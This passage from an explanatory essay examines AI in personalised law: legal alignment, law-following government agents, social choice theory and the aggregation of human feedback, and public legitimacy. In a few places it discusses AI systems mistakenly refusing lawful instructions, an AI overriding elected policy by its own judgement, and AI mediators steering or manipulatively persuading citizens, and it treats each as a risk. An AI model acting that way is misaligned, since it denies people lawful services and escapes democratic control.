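But the law will often leave the system with a choice. Suppose a statute guarantees each person at least 20 hours of care. That uses 60 hours and leaves 40. The agency could lawfully give the remaining hours to the third person, for final scores of 24, 50 and 108, or to the first, for 32, 50 and 76. The paper acknowledges this limit and describes legal alignment as a "lower bound", to which developers would have to add other aims.

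Perfect obedience can also be undesirable. People sometimes have good reason to break a minor rule, as when a driver speeds in a medical emergency, and many legal systems make some allowance for this. Civil disobedience can draw attention to an unjust law. Kolt worries that AI could detect and punish even the smallest offences, leaving people little room to resist such laws.

### The same rule for people with the same facts

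Kazeev and Phan would require every AI system to meet minimum standards, whatever values its users hold. The system would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean that AI should not help anyone undermine the rule of law, which they describe as "predictable, uniformly applied rules that bind citizens and the state". For example, an AI system should not fabricate evidence or arrange a bribe, even where bribery is normal.

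This requirement allows some personalised law, since a published formula, such as the one for day fines, can apply uniformly and still give people different results. The requirement would stop an official from giving a friend ten extra hours of care. A model that changed people's speed limits whenever the state retrained it might apply uniformly at any given moment but wouldn't be predictable.

This is still only a minimum requirement, since an agency that always gave every hour to the person who would benefit most would be applying its rule uniformly. Kazeev and Phan's objective doesn't settle what the system should aim at either, because they measure competence by the user's goal. They accept that when people disagree about the goal, choosing it is a legitimate question of values.

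### When the system writes the law it must follow

Legal alignment works best when people make the law and AI follows it. But under personalised law, a system may do both, which is an instance of a general problem Kolt calls "dizzyingly circular". If the system changes a driver's speed limit from 45 to 40, the law for that driver changes too. Telling such a system to respect speed limits would achieve nothing, because any limit it set would be correct by definition.

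Suppose the care statute guaranteed "the hours a person needs" and left the system to define need. If the system's objective included saving money, it could lower the standard from 20 hours to 15 without anyone intending it, and still comply with the statute. If the agency then trained the next version on these decisions, that version would learn 15 hours as the standard.

Governments are already giving AI a role in making general law. Kolt writes that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to write national legislation, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly has a similar plan for regulations. AI companies have gone further with their own rules. Anthropic credits several Claude models, alongside five employees, as authors of the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

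*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* compares the danger to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. One response it considers is to limit AI's role in lawmaking and keep important legal decisions in human hands. For personalised law, this could mean that the legislature fixes the objective, the minimum entitlement and the facts the system may use. The system would calculate each person's rule within those limits, and a court could strike down any rule that broke them. Officials who write detailed regulations under a statute already work under similar limits and review.

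This would break the circle only if the people setting and enforcing the limits made their own judgements. Kolt warns that the AI systems that draft laws and those that judge cases may be built on the same model. A bias in that model could then affect both the rule and the decision about whether it is lawful. A legislature that asked the same model to suggest the minimum entitlement would have the same problem.

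### When a state system should refuse an instruction

Human officials don't always follow orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders and that civil servants have a right to refuse them, although the extent of that right is unclear. Officials who carry out illegal orders may also face prosecution. An AI agent has no personal fear of punishment. Agents that served their superiors alone, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", might obey the law only when breaking it would get those superiors into trouble.

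O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should require AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders. A leader who wants to become a dictator currently needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle. Courts might punish the leader afterwards, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is enough, partly because American law often protects officials from lawsuits.

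Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that a law-following agent would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. In the care example, suppose the statute guarantees 20 hours and the system receives these instructions:

| Instruction | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Give the first person only 10 hours because she complained to a newspaper | Refuse, because both the amount and the reason are unlawful |
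| Save money, when the cheapest way is to reject requests without reading them | Look for lawful savings and refuse to use the illegal method |
| Provide 60 hours instead of 100, after Parliament has cut the budget | Carry out the cut, since everyone still gets the legal minimum |
| Tell people that their needs have fallen, when only the budget has | Refuse to make the false statement |

The third instruction may be bad policy, but the system should still follow it. If it could reject lawful policies it calculated to be harmful, the people who trained it would have a veto over an elected government.

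For the fourth, Kazeev and Phan distinguish withholding information from saying something false. When the law requires an AI system to withhold information, they think it should withhold as little as the law allows and disclose that it has done so if it can. They think it should not state a falsehood, even to benefit the person it is talking to. Falsely telling someone that their care was cut because they had improved might make them feel better, but it would hide a reason to appeal.

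It will often be unclear whether an instruction is lawful. Suppose officials give a system 10,000 instructions a year, 50 of which are illegal. If it refuses 90 percent of the illegal ones and mistakenly refuses 2 percent of the lawful ones, it will block 45 illegal instructions and 199 lawful ones. More than four in five refusals would be mistakes. Refusing can still be useful, since one of the 45 might have caused serious harm, but someone independent of the official who gave the order should review refusals quickly. In doubtful cases, the system could ask for clarification before acting, as the law sometimes requires human agents to do.

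Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as always available, because declining a task breaches none of their limits. That makes sense for a chatbot, but a public agency may be legally required to act. If its system stopped allocating care whenever it received an illegal order, all three people could lose their care. The system should instead keep the last lawful allocation in place, record the order and pass it to the reviewer.

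The hardest case is an unjust law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* says that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. It is less definite about a tax law that harms a minority that lacks the political power to change it. A system that followed every valid law could be used to persecute people, but letting it choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law. The paper suggests international human rights as a possible standard when a country's own laws violate them. A state could build that standard into its system in advance, but a government that wanted to persecute people would have a strong reason to remove it.

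## Who should set the target and how citizens' views can be combined

A government could remove safeguards from its own system, so it matters who controls the objective as well as what it contains. Engineers can't settle what the objective should be through better design, because every way of dividing the 100 hours of care favoured somebody, and choosing between them is a political decision. Citizens could vote on it, but a vote doesn't always produce a winner.

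### Three groups and no winner

Suppose a road authority must decide whether its speed-limit model should give priority to safety, speed or low cost. Three equal groups of citizens rank the options differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety | Speed | Cost |
| B | Speed | Cost | Safety |
| C | Cost | Safety | Speed |

Suppose two thirds of citizens prefer safety to speed, two thirds prefer speed to low cost, and two thirds prefer low cost to safety. Whichever goal the authority chooses, two thirds of citizens would prefer another, even though each citizen's own ranking is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet presented this paradox in 1785.

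Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If citizens first choose between safety and speed, safety wins and then loses to cost. If they first choose between speed and cost, speed wins and then loses to safety.

Such cycles seem to be rare in elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle. This may be because many voters place parties on a line, such as from left to right. If everyone places the options on the same line and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces a winner. For example, if five legislators want speed limits of 40, 45, 50, 60 and 70, a limit of 50 beats any alternative by at least three votes to two. Morreau points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (2025) that no such line fits the rankings in Condorcet's paradox.

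Weights for several aims are harder to order along a single line. If the three people who needed care voted on how to divide the hours, and each wanted as many as possible, any division would lose to one that took somebody's hours and shared them between the other two. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a mathematical result that cycles become almost certain as more people rate an AI system's responses. The result assumes that people's preferences can take almost any form, so it doesn't contradict the evidence from elections. A legislature will probably get a winner if it votes on a single number, but it has less reason to expect one if it divides weight among several aims.

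### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better than majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain the conditions he set:

- The method must work whatever rankings people have.
- It must produce a complete ranking without cycles.
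- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree.
- The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions. Under a dictatorship, the collective ranking follows one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants.

Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual way out is to relax the last condition. Many voting methods then become possible, but they can disagree. In an example from their paper, 23 people rank three options, which could again be safety, speed and cost:

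| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Safety, speed, cost |
| 4 | Safety, cost, speed |
| 9 | Speed, cost, safety |
| 4 | Cost, safety, speed |
| 2 | Cost, speed, safety |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Cost wins with 25 points, ahead of speed with 24 and safety with 20. Instant runoff eliminates cost, which has the fewest first places, and safety then beats speed by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, so the method ignores the narrowest one (safety over speed) and puts speed first.

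The Borda result also shows the effect of relaxing the last condition. Safety came last, but without it as an option, speed would have beaten cost by 13 votes to 10.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train AI on human feedback while treating everyone equally. This is right in that several rules can reasonably be called fair, and somebody has to choose between them. But the theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that every vote will end in a cycle. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule works well.

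Arrow's conditions use only rankings, which leave out how much people care. Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that good social decisions need more information, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. A state that wants to weigh one person's injury against another's lost time has to accept Sen's view, at least roughly.

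### What pooled preferences leave out

AI companies already combine many people's views when they train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers train a scoring model to predict these choices, and then train the AI system to produce responses that score highly. A state could do the same with pairs of possible decisions about benefits or speed limits.

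Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions this scoring model ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore favours options that many people find acceptable over options with strong but narrower support. As in a Borda count, adding near-copies of one option can change the scores of the others. Real scoring models must also apply one set of learned patterns to every question, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which this leads a model to give a lower score to the response everyone prefers. Later training can also amplify the majority's views.

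For public decisions, the most important information lost is how strongly people feel. Suppose a higher speed limit is worth $1 each to 90 commuters and costs ten residents $20 each. The higher limit causes a net loss of $110, but 90 percent of people choose it. With only one comparison from each person, we can't distinguish this case from one in which the residents hardly mind. Halpern and colleagues report that under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person would be enough to account for such differences.

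Pooling also involves an unstated decision about whose views count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, pooled training has the same effect on people's welfare as answering each question with the choice of a randomly picked participant. If 80 of 100 participants commute by car, car commuters decide 80 percent of the questions, even if most of the city's residents travel by bus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained by an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't serve society's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing participants who resemble the population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

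Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a way to protect people who lose out. The system would maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum, by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Both pooled training and simply maximising total welfare left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The minimum prevented large losses, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mainly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to meet without making others worse off.

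This tool is useful for a state that has decided to protect minorities, but it doesn't determine how high the minimum should be. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and minimums holds a lot of power, and they leave open who that should be.

Another proposal, the "maximal lottery", deals with cycles by choosing at random. It sets each option's probability so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the example with three equal groups, safety, speed and cost would each have a one-in-three chance. This may suit a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but a road authority would find it harder to justify to a driver why a lottery had decided how much safety mattered.

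### Legislators or past judges

Under Casey and Niblett's main approach, legislators fix the weights before the system issues any commands, and voters can then remove the legislators who chose those weights. Casey and Niblett expect conventional lawmaking to survive where legislators can't agree on weights, as may happen with criminal sentencing. But they also ask whether a law is legitimate if nobody can identify its purpose.

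Their alternative is to copy past judicial decisions. They point out that this would repeat judges' shared biases and outdated priorities, and would also reduce the number of new rulings. If courts decided 1,000 disputes a year about who counts as an employee, and a model took over 950 of them, judges would produce 500 new rulings in ten years instead of 10,000, leaving them few chances to adapt the law to new kinds of work.

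A model trained to copy judges would also have to combine different views, because judges have different priorities. If it were trained on all their rulings, a judge who had decided 300 cases would probably influence it about three times as much as one who had decided 100, even though nobody had chosen to give that judge more say.

### Citizens as authors

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a system can work well and still provoke a political crisis if people don't accept its makers' right to set the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy. Abiri recommends that institutions the public already recognises make the rules for AI and explain them in familiar ways, and that people have a real chance to challenge them.

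For a personal speed limit, this would mean that a parliament enacted the weights and published them in plain language, with a record of every change. If a contractor chose the weights, a good appeals process would not make up for the lack of public authorship. Abiri makes a similar criticism of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board's procedures can make those decisions less arbitrary, but they can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

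Abiri's earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) goes further. The public would help write a constitution for AI, and an AI Court would choose cases and set precedents on what it meant. The law would require developers to train all models above a certain size or capability on the constitution and the precedents. The court would keep producing new rulings, which a system that only copied past judges would lack. But a constitution is likely to contain general principles, such as fairness or priority for the worst off, that don't specify the weights, so the court would end up choosing many of them. Voters can't remove judges as easily as they can remove legislators.

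Citizens could also discuss the options before voting. Discussion can end a cycle even if each group keeps a different first choice. Suppose group C, which wants low cost above all, hears from commuters and makes speed its second choice instead of safety. Speed now wins, because groups B and C prefer it to safety and groups A and B prefer it to low cost. Discussion won't always end a cycle, though, and a small assembly's conclusions may not persuade citizens who weren't there.

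AI could help more people take part in setting the target. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find shared positions, and online platforms that gather opinions from large numbers of people. An AI mediator could also steer the result, since language models have persuaded people in conversation even without personal data about them.

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that language models can differ in their moral judgments. Engel and his colleagues gave four models dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. When the choice was whether to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, all four models chose to divert it more often than human participants did. In two other versions, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice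 the one person, while Gemini, Mistral and Llama usually did so. Instructions to follow a particular moral theory had a large effect on Gemini but little on Llama. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may respond differently. A public body could still test for such differences by giving several AI mediators the same discussions and checking whether they recommended different weights.

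For duties such as speed limits, it is probably best for a representative assembly to recommend weights and for the legislature to enact or reject them. The assembly can spend time on a difficult trade-off, and voters can hold legislators responsible for the decision. A default rule for inheritance needs less of this, because people who dislike it can write a will.

### Discovering what a law is for

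Klass objects to having legislators choose a law's goals and weights and then hand the work to computer scientists and statisticians. People usually work out what they want while working out how to get it. As legislators consider possible means, they revise some goals, add others and occasionally give one up. Fixing every goal and weight beforehand would require a "practical omniscience" that they are unlikely to have.

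The earlier formula for speed limits shows how this could happen. It balanced crash harm against travel time, and a driver eight times as risky as another got a limit of 30 instead of 60. Suppose legislators approve the formula, and then learn that many drivers with a limit of 30 live in villages without a bus and can no longer get to work on time. They could give travel time more weight, but that would raise every driver's limit by the same proportion. Raising the limits of 30 to 40 would require a weight about 2.4 times as large, which would also raise the safer drivers' limits from 60 to 80.

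The legislators have discovered that their formula left out the goal of ensuring that people without other transport can get to work. Revising the formula's weights would not be enough to fix this, so the legislators would also need the power to add a goal, set a minimum or withdraw the law.

Review dates would give legislators regular opportunities to reconsider the objective. They could also start before the law takes effect, by applying a draft formula to past records and looking at the limits it would produce. Engel thinks AI could make this learning easier, because governments could simulate different policies and measure the effects of the first version in detail. Klass considers algorithmic lawmaking incompatible with reasoning about ends. That seems too strong if legislators keep returning to the objective, but it is a fair criticism of a system they set up once and leave alone.

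Legislators also pass ordinary laws without knowing all their effects, but police officers and judges can often make allowances until the legislature amends the law. A model will keep applying the objective exactly as written.

Reviews have weaknesses too. The state will have data on crashes and journey times because the formula uses them, but it may have none on people who lost their jobs. Reviewers would need to hear from drivers as well as look at the figures. Frequent changes would also make it harder for people to plan.

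If voters' preferences form a cycle, each review could replace the current priority with another. The state could prevent this by requiring more than two thirds of the vote for a change. In the example with three equal groups, no proposal would pass, so whichever priority was chosen first would stay in place.

### What makes people accept a decision

Having a say in the process and getting good results may each make people more willing to accept a decision. Engel and two colleagues compared these two effects in a laboratory experiment. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 percent of it as tax, which would go to one or more of ten organisations. By default, chance decided which organisation received the money. Participants could pay to influence the choice instead, and how much influence they got depended on the voting rule.

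People paid more for rules that gave them more influence, and they were also more honest about their tax. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people valued influence mainly as a way to get the result they wanted, rather than for its own sake, because most participants correctly expected others to vote for organisations that they liked too. If so, a vote on speed limits might do less to win over people who expected to lose it. The experiment didn't test this directly, because its participants largely agreed about where the money should go.

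How officials treat people also matters. In *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?*, Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025) asked 1,040 urban residents of China to read about government controls in an unnamed country. The descriptions varied in whether the government issued formal rules, published them, trained officials to apply them accurately and explained its actions to people who asked. The overall results of the controls, such as the share of social media posts that officials censored, were the same in every description.

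Issuing or publishing rules had no significant effect on perceived legitimacy. Training officials raised it by about 0.15 standard deviations, and explaining decisions raised it by about 0.3. An increase of 0.3 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to above about 62 percent of it. The study wasn't about AI, and people in other countries may respond differently, but it suggests that publishing a model's weights may not reassure many people unless somebody also answers their questions. Publication would still help journalists, courts and anyone trying to show that the weights were unfair.

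Whether people accept an algorithm seems to depend on what it does. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,246 Kenyans. They read about court decisions on simple rules, such as a ban on riding motorcycle taxis in a shopping mall. In each version, either a human researcher or a computer program had advised the court. Participants considered the decisions no less legitimate when the advice came from a program.

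In every version, however, a court made the final decision. The paper cites other studies in which people preferred humans to algorithms for decisions about hiring and university admission, and considered machine judges less legitimate when they decided disputed facts. According to Engel, early research found a general aversion to algorithms, but more recent studies show that attitudes depend on context and on how governments design the system. None of these experiments placed people under a rule that differed from their neighbour's, so the results are only indirect evidence about personalised law.

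They are also evidence about perceived legitimacy, which can rise even when a government's right to act has not changed. In the study by Fu and colleagues, consistent enforcement made people more accepting even of censorship. Engel notes that governments may use AI to win support by personalising the information they give people. A road authority could explain each driver's speed limit using whichever reasons that driver would find most convincing. More drivers might then accept their limits, even if a contractor had chosen the weights and no legislator had seen them.
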